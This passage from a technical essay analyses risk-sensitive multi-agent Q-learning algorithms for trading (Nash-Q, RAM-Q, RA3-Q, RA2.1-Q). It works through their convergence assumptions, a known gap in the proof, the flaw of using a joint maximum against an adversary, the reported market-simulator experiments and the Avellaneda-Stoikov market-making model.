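1. Compute an equilibrium of the stage game in the current state $s$. Each agent plays its part of it, apart from an occasional random action.
2. Observe both actions, both rewards and the next state $s'$.
3. Compute an equilibrium $(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ of the stage game in $s'$.
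4. Update the table of each agent $k$:

$$Q^k(s,a^1,a^2) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^k(s,a^1,a^2) + \alpha\big[r^k + \gamma\,\pi^1 Q^k(s')\,\pi^2\big].$$

The product $\pi^1 Q^k(s')\,\pi^2$ is the average of agent $k$'s table in $s'$ when both agents play the equilibrium.

Suppose the firm's cell holds 5, it receives a reward of 2, the next state is the game above, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The equilibrium there is "cautious, shock", worth 1 to the firm, so the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. An agent using ordinary Q-learning would take the highest cell and get 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which assumes the adversary will leave the market calm.

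Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that Nash-Q has the same structure as Minimax-Q, Littman's earlier algorithm for zero-sum games. Minimax-Q needs only one table and finds each equilibrium with a linear program, which is standard and fast to solve, while Nash-Q needs a table for every agent and a harder quadratic program. RAM-Q solves a quadratic program of this kind twice per step, and Gao and colleagues list the amount of computation among its drawbacks.

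### Why an agent needs its opponent's reward

An agent that can't observe its opponent's reward can't carry out step 4 for the opponent's table. It could still fill in its own table if it had the value of the next state, but that value depends on the equilibrium, which depends on the opponent's reward.

Suppose the firm's values stay the same, but a partner who earns whatever the firm earns replaces the adversary. The partner prefers a calm market whatever the firm does, so the equilibrium becomes "aggressive, calm" and the state is worth 10 to the firm instead of 1. The firm's own table is the same in both cases, so the firm can't use it to distinguish them. If the firm guesses wrong, the error in this state's value also spreads to the values of all the states that lead to it.

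Watching the opponent's actions helps only in part, because an opponent that has chosen "shock" 50 times may want to hurt the firm or may still be exploring. In *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, Hu considers agents that cannot observe each other's payoffs and must form beliefs about each other during play. At equilibrium, each agent's beliefs must agree with what happens, and its strategy must be a best response to those beliefs. This is a weaker requirement, since a belief can agree with everything the opponent has done and still be wrong about what it would do in other situations.

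### The update in RAM-Q

RAM-Q keeps the two tables and the equilibrium calculation, and applies an exponential utility function to each TD error. For the protagonist $P$ and the adversary $A$, the errors are

$$\delta^k = r^k + \gamma\,\pi^P Q^k(s')\,\pi^A - Q^k(s,a^P,a^A), \qquad k = P, A,$$

and the updates are

$$Q^P \leftarrow Q^P + \alpha\big(1-e^{\beta^P\delta^P}\big), \qquad Q^A \leftarrow Q^A + \alpha\big(e^{\beta^A\delta^A}-1\big),$$

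with $\beta^P < 0$ and $\beta^A > 0$. In the example above, the firm's TD error is 2.9 − 5 = −2.1. At $\beta^P = -0.1$, its cell falls by 0.234α. The learning rate $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times that the agents have tried this pair of actions in this state.

Gao and colleagues assume that each agent can observe the other's immediate reward. In their published algorithm, a single program holds both agents' tables, computes both strategies and receives both rewards.

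### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that the two tables converge with probability 1 to limits $Q_P^*$ and $Q_A^*$, and that the equilibrium of these tables is an equilibrium of the whole game. Only the first condition below appears in the theorem's statement. The others come from its proof and from the single-agent proof it builds on.

1. The game between the two risk-sensitive objectives has a Nash equilibrium.
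2. In every stage game that arises during training, the equilibrium is either globally optimal, so that no other pair of strategies gives either agent more, or of the saddle type, so that neither agent loses if the other deviates.
3. The agents try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, with learning rates whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum.
4. The slope of each utility function stays between two positive limits.
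5. Large rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

Gao and colleagues concede that the first condition may fail in a trading market. It always holds for ordinary expected returns in discounted games with finitely many states and actions. *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2015) restates the classic result that every such game has an equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state. That result doesn't cover the exponential utility of a whole return. But RAM-Q's update, like the single-agent rule, targets the nested objective, for which the standard existence argument probably still works.

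The theorem's third condition, that the agents try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often, is demanding even in a small market. Suppose each agent has ten actions and acts at random 10% of the time. A pair of actions that neither agent's equilibrium strategy uses then comes up about once in 10,000 visits to a state. With 100 equally common states and one action per second over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the agents try that pair in a given state about once every 43 trading days.

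The fourth condition requires a truncated exponential, as in the single-agent case. The guaranteed speed of convergence depends on $\epsilon$, the lower limit of the slope. In the proof, each full sweep of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $1-\alpha\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant below 1. If $\beta^P = -0.1$ and the slope stops falling at a TD error of 20, $\epsilon$ is 0.0135. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha$ close to 1, the factor is about 0.9986, so halving the error can take around 500 sweeps. With ordinary Q-learning, the factor is 0.9 and halving the error takes seven sweeps. This is a worst-case bound, and typical errors shrink faster.

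The fifth condition suits financial data badly. Under a normal distribution, a one-second price move of ten standard deviations would not be expected once in the age of the universe, but news produces moves like that in real stocks. Gao and colleagues defend the condition because it at least allows unbounded rewards. Their proof uses it only to bound the average size of a reward and of its square, so a finite variance would be enough for convergence. The exponential objective itself needs thinner tails. If large losses are too common, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$ is infinite for a risk-averse trader, and every policy looks infinitely bad. (The printed condition also sets the average reward to zero, which would rule out any expected profit. Presumably they mean the reward minus its average.)

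### Why the kind of equilibrium matters

The second condition is meant to keep the Q-learning update a contraction, which is why Q-learning converges. An update is a contraction if, whenever two tables differ by at most $d$ in any cell, their updated versions differ by at most $\gamma d$. In a game, this requires that the equilibrium value of a state change by at most $d$ when no cell in the table changes by more than $d$.

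A globally optimal equilibrium gives each agent the highest number in its table, and the highest number can't move by more than $d$ if no cell does. The saddle case takes one more step. Let $Q$ and $\hat Q$ be two versions of the protagonist's table, with equilibrium strategies $(\pi^P,\pi^A)$ and $(\hat\pi^P,\hat\pi^A)$. Then

$$\pi^P Q\,\pi^A \;\ge\; \hat\pi^P Q\,\pi^A \;\ge\; \hat\pi^P \hat Q\,\pi^A - d \;\ge\; \hat\pi^P \hat Q\,\hat\pi^A - d.$$

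The first inequality holds because the protagonist cannot gain by leaving its equilibrium strategy. The middle inequality holds because the tables differ by at most $d$. The last is the saddle property, since the protagonist doesn't lose when the adversary leaves $\hat\pi^A$ for $\pi^A$. Swapping the two tables gives the opposite bound, so the values differ by at most $d$. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses a similar chain of inequalities for tables whose entries only fall.

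The firm's game has a saddle point at "cautious, shock", where the firm gets 1 and the adversary gets −1. The firm would get 4 if the adversary switched to calm, and the adversary would get 8 if the firm became aggressive.

Many ordinary games have neither kind of equilibrium. Suppose two traders each choose one of two exchanges and can trade only if they meet.

| | Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 |
|---|---|---|
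| Exchange 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Exchange 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting on exchange 1 is an equilibrium, but it is neither globally optimal nor a saddle. The column trader would get more, 2, if they met on exchange 2, and the row trader drops from 2 to 0 if the column trader leaves. Meeting on exchange 2 is also an equilibrium, and it fails both conditions for the same reasons with the roles reversed. In a third equilibrium, each trader goes to its own preferred exchange two-thirds of the time, and both average 0.67. This is below the 2 each could get by meeting on its preferred exchange, so it isn't globally optimal. It isn't a saddle because the row trader's average falls to 0.33 if the column trader always chooses exchange 2.

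Without the condition, a tiny change in the tables can produce a large change in value. Suppose the algorithm always selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the row trader's true payoff on exchange 1 is 2. If the algorithm estimates that payoff at 2.01, it selects exchange 1 and values the state at 2.01 for that trader. If it estimates 1.99, it selects exchange 2 and values the state at 1. A difference of 0.02 in one cell changes the trader's value by 1.01, and sampling noise can repeatedly move the estimate above and below 2.

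If each trader runs its own copy of the algorithm, the two may also select different equilibria. If the row trader selects exchange 1 and the column trader selects exchange 2, both expect a payoff of 2 and receive 0. Rawat warns that agents can diverge when they base their updates on different equilibria.

### A gap in the proof

Two years after the original algorithm appeared, *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) showed that the algorithm's convergence proof was incomplete. The proof depended on a lemma that the update is a contraction. Bowling found a flaw in the lemma's proof, gave a counterexample, and proposed stronger assumptions under which the lemma holds.

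A single stage game can show why the original condition is too weak.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

"Top, left" is a globally optimal equilibrium worth 2 to each agent, and "bottom, right" is a saddle-type equilibrium worth 0 to each. Both meet the second condition, so an algorithm that switches between them changes the value by 2 even if the tables stay the same. An algorithm that always uses the same kind of equilibrium avoids this problem, because all globally optimal equilibria of a game have the same value, and so do all saddle-type ones. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) proves this for saddles. In Rawat's statement of the 2003 theorem, either every stage game has a global optimum or every stage game has a saddle, and the agents consistently update at that kind of equilibrium.

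Gao and colleagues use the older condition, which allows either kind of equilibrium in each stage game, and take the contraction result from the 1998 paper, so RAM-Q's theorem has the gap that Bowling found. They cite Bowling only to say that the assumptions break easily in training. The later condition should close the gap, because the rest of the proof needs only the contraction.

The repaired condition is still hard to check because it must hold for every intermediate table that arises in training, and Bowling and Veloso consider it impossible to predict whether it will keep holding. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* claims weaker assumptions than Hu and Wellman's for its own algorithms, but its proof also requires a global optimum or a saddle point.

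The usual reply is that Nash-Q often converges anyway. Hu and Wellman tested it on two two-agent grid games whose stage games violated the condition. Learning always converged in the first game, which has unique equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three different sets of them. *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) calls the condition restrictive but notes that similar methods can converge in practice without it.

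The grid results suggest that having one set of equilibrium values matters more than meeting the formal condition, though two small games can't establish this. There is no comparable evidence for RAM-Q, because Gao and colleagues tested RA3-Q instead in their trading experiments. RA3-Q drops the equilibrium calculation and has no convergence theorem.

### When the opponent's reward comes free

The strongest assumptions become harmless in one important case. Gao and colleagues don't make the following argument, but it follows from their own update rules. Let the adversary's reward be the negative of the protagonist's, $r^A = -r^P$, and let the risk coefficients be equal and opposite, $\beta^P = -b$ and $\beta^A = b$. If $X$ is the protagonist's return, the adversary's printed objective is

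$$\tilde J^A = \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{b(-X)}\big] = -\left(\frac{1}{-b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-bX}\big]\right) = -\tilde J^P.$$

The objectives are exact opposites, including all the terms beyond the mean and the variance, so the game is zero-sum.

The tables are opposites too. Both start at zero, so $Q^A = -Q^P$ at the beginning. Suppose this still holds before some later step. Both updates use the same pair of strategies in the next state, so the adversary's value there is the negative of the protagonist's, and therefore $\delta^A = -\delta^P$. The adversary's cell changes by

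$$\alpha\big(e^{b\delta^A}-1\big) = \alpha\big(e^{-b\delta^P}-1\big) = -\,\alpha\big(1-e^{-b\delta^P}\big),$$

which is the protagonist's change with the sign reversed. So $Q^A = -Q^P$ after the step as well, and by induction throughout training. In the earlier example, the firm's cell falls by 0.234α and the adversary's rises by 0.234α. The argument requires both tables to use the same learning rate, and the designer must truncate the two utility functions at mirrored points.

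Each agent can now calculate the other's reward by changing the sign of its own, so it doesn't need to observe that reward, but it must still observe the other's actions. Training uses one table instead of two and a linear program instead of a quadratic one.

The theorem's second condition also holds automatically, because every stage game in training is zero-sum. An agent that leaves its equilibrium strategy in such a game can't gain, so its opponent can't lose. Every equilibrium is therefore a saddle, and Bowling's objection no longer applies. For the nested objective, an equilibrium is also guaranteed to exist. Changing the next state's values by at most $d$ changes their certainty equivalent by at most $d$, and changing the payoffs of a zero-sum stage game by at most $d$ changes its value by at most $d$, so the update is a contraction with a unique solution. Only the conditions on exploration,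 slopes and tails remain.

The two coefficients must be equal and opposite here, but Gao and colleagues require only that $\beta^P$ is negative and $\beta^A$ positive. Suppose the adversary picks one of three markets and the protagonist makes no choice. The table gives each agent's certainty equivalent, with $\beta^P = -0.1$.

| Market pays the protagonist | Protagonist | Adversary, $\beta^A = 0.1$ | Adversary, $\beta^A = 0.3$ |
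|---|---|---|---|
| a certain 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a certain 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 or −2.6 with equal odds | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.61 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, the adversary picks the certain 0, which is the worst market for the protagonist. With 0.3, its reward for variability is large enough that it picks the gamble, which is also better for the protagonist than the certain 0. This equilibrium isn't a saddle, because the protagonist would do worse if the adversary switched to the certain 0. It isn't globally optimal either, because the certain 1 would be better for the protagonist. Training would probably still converge in such a simple game, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

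The protagonist can infer the adversary's reward in this case because the rewards are still opposites. More generally, it can do so whenever the designer calculates the adversary's reward from quantities the protagonist already sees. In RACER, for instance, a protagonist that knew the current penalty weights could calculate the adversary's reward exactly, but the game would not be zero-sum, so it might not have a saddle point.

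If the adversary instead earns its own trading profit, the protagonist would have to know the adversary's holdings to infer its reward. When both agents hold 100 shares and the price rises by three cents, both receive $3. In the next second, if their holdings differ, their rewards may be opposite.

### Simulators and live markets

In a simulator, the designer sets the adversary's reward and can pass it to any agent that needs it. Setting it to the negative of the protagonist's reward takes one line of code. Agents also need to observe each other's rewards only during training. A trained RAM-Q protagonist looks up the state, computes its equilibrium strategy from the stored tables and acts, without observing any rewards. Similarly, in one of Subramanian and colleagues' algorithms, agents see each other's actions and rewards during training but only their own local observations afterwards.

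An agent that keeps learning in a live market has a much harder problem, because a trade alone doesn't reveal a rival's profit and often doesn't reveal who the rival is. Suppose a rival sells 1,000 shares at two cents below what it paid. The rival may have made a mistake, or it may be an index fund that has to sell today, or a bank whose gain on an option more than covers the loss. A live market also has far more than two traders, each with its own aims.

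*Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (Chasparis, 2017) contrasts Nash-Q with payoff-based learning, in which each agent sees only its own payoff. For repeated games with a fixed set of payoffs, Chasparis reports that fully independent Q-learners provably reach an equilibrium only in two-player games that are either zero-sum or partnerships. A version in which agents revise their value estimates more slowly than their strategies also converges in zero-sum Markov games. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) discusses agents that may not know they have an opponent. According to that review, most earlier convergent algorithms involve coordination between the players and are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as the natural behavior of self-interested agents, a description that fits RAM-Q well.

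A trader can also train without observing its rivals' rewards by treating the rivals as a single zero-sum adversary. The min-max floor then holds whatever the rivals' goals are, provided they take only actions the adversary is permitted, but the trader may be too cautious. For example, if the firm's counterpart is actually the partner who shares its earnings, the cautious policy earns 4 in the calm market, while the aggressive policy would have earned 10.

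## The practical algorithm and its trading test

Gao and colleagues ran their trading experiments with RA3-Q, which keeps the risk-averse protagonist and risk-seeking adversary of RAM-Q but replaces the equilibrium calculation with a simple maximum. RA3-Q is easier to understand after RA2-Q, the single-agent algorithm it extends.

### Several tables for one trader

RA2-Q trains $k$ Q-tables in parallel on the same stream of trades. To choose an action at each step, it picks one table at random and lowers its entries by $\lambda_P$ times the ensemble variance, much as Pan and colleagues do for their protagonist. The agent usually takes the action with the highest adjusted value, and occasionally a random one. Each table then learns by the rule of Shen and colleagues, which penalises return variance by applying the utility function to the TD error.

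The tables would stay identical if they were all updated on the same steps. At each step, RA2-Q therefore draws a number for each table from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 and updates the table only if the number is exactly 1, which happens 37% of the time. The idea comes from the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws many random samples from one data set, with repeats, to see how much an estimate varies. A true bootstrap would update a table twice on a step that drew a 2, but the published version of RA2-Q skips the update.

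RA2-Q has a convergence theorem showing that, provided the agent keeps trying every action, all $k$ tables approach the same limit as a single table trained by the plain rule, which Gao and colleagues call RAQL. The variance penalty therefore changes which actions the agent tries but not the limit. If a trained RA2-Q agent does better than a trained RAQL agent, the reason must be either that training stopped before the limit or luck.

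Training probably does stop well before the limit. Take a cell that always pays 1, with nothing afterwards. It starts at 0 and should end at 1. With the printed learning rates and $\beta = -0.1$, RA2-Q's tables reach only about 0.5 after 1,000 visits, because a small $\beta$ also makes the updates small. (The figure depends on the units of the reward, and the paper doesn't give the $\beta$, $k$ or $\lambda_P$ of its experiments.)

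### One step of RA3-Q

RA3-Q gives the protagonist $k$ tables and the adversary another $k$. Each has a cell for every state and pair of actions, and all cells start at zero. One step runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the protagonist's tables at random and subtract $\lambda_P$ times the disagreement among its $k$ tables.
2. Pick one of the adversary's tables at random and add $\lambda_A$ times the disagreement among its own.
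3. In the protagonist's adjusted table, find the pair of actions with the highest value in the current state. The protagonist plays its half of that pair, apart from an occasional random action. The adversary does the same with its own table.
4. Record both actions, both rewards and the next state $s'$.
5. Add one to the number of visits to this pair of actions in this state, and set the learning rate $\alpha$ to one divided by that number.
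6. Draw the random mask. For every $i$ that drew a 1, update the protagonist's table $i$ by

$$Q_P^i(s,a_P,a_A) \leftarrow Q_P^i(s,a_P,a_A) + \alpha\big(1-e^{\beta^P\delta}\big),$$

$$\delta = r^P + \gamma \max_{a'_P,\,a'_A} Q_P^i(s',a'_P,a'_A) - Q_P^i(s,a_P,a_A),$$

and update the adversary's table $i$ in the same way, with its own reward and $e^{\beta^A\delta}-1$.

At the end, the algorithm returns the average of each agent's $k$ tables.

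RA3-Q only looks up the largest number in a table, whereas RAM-Q solves quadratic programs. Step 4 of RA3-Q records both rewards, but the protagonist's update uses only its own reward and the two actions, so the protagonist needs to observe the adversary's actions but not its reward.

Step 5 slows learning further. RA2-Q counts updates separately for each table, but RA3-Q counts every visit, including the 63% that don't update a given table. The cell whose reward is always 1 would have a value of about 0.23 after 1,000 visits.

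### A protagonist that counts on help

The maximum in the update runs over both agents' actions. Suppose the protagonist's table holds these values in the next state:

| | Adversary leaves the market alone | Adversary disturbs it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 3 | −5 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

The largest number is 3, so the protagonist values the state at 3 and plans to trade. That value is correct only if the adversary leaves the market alone. Under max-min, the protagonist would compare the worst number in each row, −5 for trading and 1 for waiting, so it would value the state at 1 and wait.

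The error spreads to earlier states. Suppose an action leads to this state with no immediate reward, the action's cell currently holds 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the joint maximum, the TD error is 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, and at $\beta^P = -0.1$ the cell rises by 0.156α, so the protagonist learns to seek out this state. With max-min, the TD error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the cell falls by 0.010α, so the protagonist learns to avoid it.

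If the game is zero-sum, the adversary's table holds −3 and 5 for trading and −1 for waiting. Its joint maximum is 5, for "trade, disturb", so the adversary disturbs. The protagonist trades and loses 5. The adversary's choice also assumed that its opponent would take the action best for the adversary, and here the protagonist did. Before the move, the protagonist's estimated payoff was 3 and the adversary's was 5, although the two payoffs always sum to zero.

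Risk aversion doesn't fix this. The utility function penalises randomness in a cell's outcome, and here every cell's outcome is deterministic. The disagreement penalty can help for a while, because the protagonist's tables are rarely updated on undisturbed trades if the adversary nearly always disturbs. But with $\lambda_P = 0.1$, the variance among the tables would have to exceed 20 to bring the 3 below 1, and that variance shrinks as training continues.

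*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) has the agent use the joint maximum as its value when the opponent is a friend and the minimax value when it is a foe. According to Rawat, the method always converges, but the designer has to know in advance which kind of opponent the agent faces. *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games* adds that the limit need not be a Nash equilibrium. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the friend rule in games without conflict, where optimism about the other agent helps both reach the outcome they prefer. RA3-Q, as printed, applies the friend rule to an agent its designers built as a foe.

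Switching to the foe rule would take some extra computation, because the best defence can require randomising. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) showed this with a simple two-player game. In the game of one-cent price moves, where the trader buys or sells and the opponent pushes the price up or down, the joint maximum is +1. Taking the worst number in each row gives −1, which is too pessimistic because the trader can randomise. The true value is 0, and finding it takes a linear program.

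The harm from the joint maximum depends on the adversary's power. If the adversary's choice never changes an entry by more than $d$, the joint maximum exceeds the max-min value by at most $d$ in any one state. An adversary that can change a trader's result by only a hundredth of a cent barely distorts the value, but it is also of little use in training.

### The fixed-opponent argument

Gao and colleagues say that RA3-Q has no convergence guarantee while both agents learn, but they argue in the appendix that if the adversary keeps to a fixed policy $\pi^A_0$, the protagonist's tables converge to the best response to that policy.

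The proof shows that the update is a contraction, and that part works. The limit it finds solves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta^P\delta}\big] = 1,$$

where $\delta$ is the protagonist's TD error from step 6. The fixed policy $\pi^A_0$ appears only as a remark beside the equation. The maximum still runs over the adversary's actions, as if the protagonist could choose them. Suppose the fixed adversary disturbs the market half the time. Trading then pays −1 on average and waiting pays 1, so the best response is to wait. The equation still gives 3 and trading.

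A best response needs a target that contains the adversary's policy, for instance

$$\gamma \max_{a'_P} \sum_{a'_A} \pi^A_0(a'_A \mid s')\, Q(s',a'_P,a'_A).$$

With this target, the protagonist trades if the adversary disturbs less than 25% of the time, since $3 - 8p = 1$ at $p = 0.25$. If the protagonist also applied the exponential utility to the adversary's choice, this threshold would fall from 25% to about 18% at $\beta^P = -0.1$.

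If the fixed adversary always disturbs, the protagonist never sees an undisturbed trade, and the cell for that outcome stays at its starting value of zero. The protagonist then waits, but only because waiting earns 1, which is more than zero. If waiting lost 1 instead, the highest values in the state would be the zeros in the two cells that the protagonist never sees, one for trading and one for waiting. The two actions would then be tied, and the protagonist could trade and lose 5.

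The proof assumes that the adversary is fixed but never uses that assumption. The protagonist's target contains only its own table, so the adversary's policy affects which cells the protagonist visits but not the values they converge to. The same argument should cover two agents that both learn, as long as they keep trying every pair of actions in every state. The printed algorithm therefore probably converges, but to the values that a cooperative opponent would allow.

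This analysis is based on the pseudocode, and the experiments may have used different code. *System and Method for Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2022), a patent application on the same algorithms, describes RA3-Q with RAM-Q's equilibrium updates. It later claims that the tables converge to a limit whose formula contains a maximum, although its summary table lists RA3-Q as having no convergence guarantee. If the experiments used the equilibrium updates, the joint-maximum problem does not arise, but most of the reduction in computation is lost.

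In the application, the protagonist can also use a simpler utility function that multiplies negative TD errors by $0.5$ and positive ones by $0.1$, so a negative error counts five times as much as a positive error of the same size. This function meets the theorem's slope condition without the truncation that an exponential utility needs.

### Two tests in a replayed market

The experiments used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator. One agent replayed public order data for a single stock, which the paper doesn't name. The learning agents saw only their holdings and the volume imbalance. Once a second they could place a buy or sell order at one of six price levels, or do nothing, so each had 13 actions. If the adversary had the same 13 actions, each table needed 169 cells per state.

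The paper doesn't define the adversary's reward or explain how the adversary could hurt the protagonist in this market. The replayed orders don't respond to either agent, so presumably the adversary affected the protagonist through its own orders, for example by taking shares the protagonist would have bought or by distorting the volume imbalance.

Gao and colleagues trained RA2-Q and RA3-Q under the same conditions, then tested each in two disturbed markets, one with the adversary from RA3-Q's training and one with zero-intelligence traders, which place orders at random. They scored both by Sharpe ratio, using what they call cross-validation with 80 experiments.

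| | Trained adversary | Random traders |
|---|---|---|
| RA2-Q | 0.5269 | 0.9538 |
| RA3-Q | 0.9347 | 1.0692 |

RA3-Q scored 77% higher in the first market and 12% higher in the second.

The larger gap, in the first test, is less informative because RA3-Q had trained against that same adversary (grade 1), while nothing in RA2-Q's training resembled a hostile trader (grade 4). An agent that has practiced against an opponent should beat one that hasn't. The test with random traders is fairer because it is grade 4 for both agents, and there the lead shrinks to 0.115.

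A lead of that size could easily be chance. The paper gives no error bars, but a rough estimate is possible. If a Sharpe ratio $S$ comes from the profits of $n$ independent runs, and those profits are roughly normal, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+S^2/2}{n}}.$$

With $S = 1$ and $n = 80$ this is 0.14. The lead among random traders is then 0.6 standard errors of the difference, and the lead against the adversary is 2.3, so the second lead is probably real on this stock. But it's unclear whether the 80 experiments were 80 separately trained agents or 80 tests of one trained agent. If they were tests of one agent, the estimate leaves out the variation between training runs, which was large in Yang's experiment with five random seeds. *Reinforcement learning challenges in the real-world*, a post by RBC Borealis, the institute where the work was done, repeats the four scores without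 a measure of spread.

Two missing comparisons make the result harder to interpret. The paper doesn't report how the agents performed without disturbance, so RA3-Q may simply have been the better trader, disturbed or not. Also, no agent trained with random traders in its market. Pan and colleagues' driving experiment included such a control, and random interference during training brought much of the improvement in undisturbed driving. RA3-Q's advantage could similarly come from training in a busier market rather than from an adversary that aimed to do harm.

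The good score against the adversary is a little surprising given the joint maximum. The program may have used a different update. Or the adversary may have been able to change the protagonist's rewards only slightly, so that the optimism did little harm, though that fits poorly with RA2-Q's low score of 0.53 against the same adversary. Most of the benefit may also have come through the rewards. Even an over-optimistic protagonist records what it actually earned in the situations the adversary created, and with a reward every second, the immediate result may matter more than the value of the next state.

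### The tournament that RA2.1-Q won

Gao and colleagues left their third practical algorithm, RA2.1-Q, out of the robustness tests. It has no adversary and combines the risk-averse utility with a noise-reduction method that Martin Wainwright published for ordinary Q-learning in 2019.

Wainwright's method periodically freezes a copy of the table and estimates that copy's updates accurately by averaging over many samples. Until the next freeze, it uses each new sample only to estimate the difference between the current table's update and the frozen copy's. The same sampling noise affects both updates, so it mostly cancels. If an action's reward is 20 or −20 with equal probability, one sample has a standard deviation of 20 and an average over 100 samples has a standard deviation of 2, while the reward drops out of the difference entirely. With a curved utility function, the noise cancels only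 partly, and Gao and colleagues could not prove that RA2.1-Q converges.

They compared it with RAQL and RA2-Q using empirical game theory, which treats each learning algorithm as a strategy and estimates the payoffs by simulation. Two agents, each trained by one of the three algorithms, trade in the same market, and each agent's payoff is its Sharpe ratio. The table shows the row algorithm's payoff against the column algorithm over 80 simulations.

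| | Against RAQL | Against RA2-Q | Against RA2.1-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAQL | 0.913 | 0.731 | 0.679 |
| RA2-Q | 0.797 | 1.030 | 0.777 |
| RA2.1-Q | 1.079 | 1.439 | 2.218 |

RA2.1-Q has the highest score in every column, so it is a trader's best choice whatever the other trader uses. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to use it. By the same rough formula as before, its lead is within the noise (0.9 standard errors) when the opponent uses RAQL, but far outside it when the opponent also uses RA2.1-Q.

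The paper also says that RA2-Q did better than RAQL, but the table only partly supports this. When the two meet, RA2-Q scores 0.797 and RAQL scores 0.731. But against a RAQL opponent, another RAQL agent scores 0.913, which is higher than RA2-Q's 0.797. Gao and colleagues plot how a population of traders would change if algorithms that score above the average became more common. Without RA2.1-Q, RA2-Q would spread only if more than 28% of the traders used it at the start. Below that, RAQL would take over. Since the two algorithms have the same theoretical limit, these differences can only reflect unfinished training or chance.

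The theory that accompanies the tournament doesn't cover the table. Gao and colleagues prove that with enough simulations, an equilibrium of the estimated game is close to an equilibrium of the true one. Their theorem defines the payoff as the mean minus a multiple of the variance, but the table uses Sharpe ratios. The theorem also asks for far more data. If payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$, then for two players and three strategies at 95% confidence, the first of its two conditions is

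$$n \ge 58\,\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any payoff. An error of a tenth of $R$ takes about 5,800 simulations. With 80, the guaranteed error is no better than $0.85R$, and a player might then gain up to $1.7R$ by leaving the supposed equilibrium, when no change of strategy could ever gain more than $2R$. Bounds of this kind are conservative, and the actual errors are probably much smaller.

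RA2.1-Q's pseudocode has a puzzle of its own. The text says that the algorithm applies the utility function to the TD error, like the others. The printed version applies it to the whole target, so that the table settles at

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[1-e^{\beta\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)}\Big].$$

At $\beta = -0.1$, a reward of 1 in this step is worth 0.095. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same reward one step later is worth 0.0085, which is 9% as much instead of the intended 90%. If the program followed the printed rule, the agent that won the tournament gave little weight to rewards beyond the next second. That might suit a market where each second's reward is mostly noise. It might also produce small, cautious positions, which can have a high Sharpe ratio and still earn very little. The paper doesn't report profits.

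Only RA2-Q was tested in both experiments, and it faced different opponents in each, so its scores can't be used to compare RA2.1-Q with RA3-Q. The tournament did not include RA3-Q, and RA2.1-Q was never tested against the trained adversary. RA2.1-Q, which needs less computation and has no adversary to train, might have withstood the disturbances as well as RA3-Q did.

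## An adversary that controls a market maker's environment

In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) trained a market maker in a standard mathematical model and let an adversary choose the model's parameters. The equations show clearly how the adversary can hurt the market maker, which Gao and colleagues did not explain for their later game. One step of Spooner and Savani's game is simple enough to solve by hand.

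### Quotes and inventory

A market maker buys at its bid price and sells at its ask price. With a bid of $99.30 and an ask of $100.70, it earns the $1.40 spread if one trader sells it a share and another buys a share from it before the price moves. But orders arrive at random, so five traders in a row may each sell it a share. It then holds five shares and loses money if the price falls. This is inventory risk, and it is worse when the sellers know the price is about to fall.

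The model comes from Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*. The mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask in the market, starts at 100 and follows a random walk with a standard deviation of 2 over a session. A session has 200 steps. In each step, a quote at distance $\delta$ from the mid-price fills with probability

$$0.005 \times A\,e^{-k\delta},$$

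where $A$ is the rate at which orders arrive and $k$ reflects how much other traders offer near the mid-price. With their values of $A = 140$ and $k = 1.5$, a quote at the mid-price fills 70% of the time and a quote 70 cents away 24% of the time.

Avellaneda and Stoikov solve this for a market maker with exponential utility, in two stages. The market maker first works out its reservation price, which is what a share is worth to it given the $q$ shares it already holds:

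$$s - q\,\rho\,\sigma^2\,(T-t).$$

Here $s$ is the mid-price, $\rho$ the degree of risk aversion, $\sigma$ the volatility and $T-t$ the remaining share of the session. It then places its two quotes symmetrically around that price, with a spread of

$$\rho\,\sigma^2\,(T-t) + \frac{2}{\rho}\log\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{k}\Big).$$

If $\rho = 0.1$ and the market maker starts the session with two shares, the reservation price is 99.20 and the spread is 1.69, so it bids about 98.35 and asks about 100.05. It then has a 65% chance of selling in the next step and a 6% chance of buying, so its inventory tends to return to zero.

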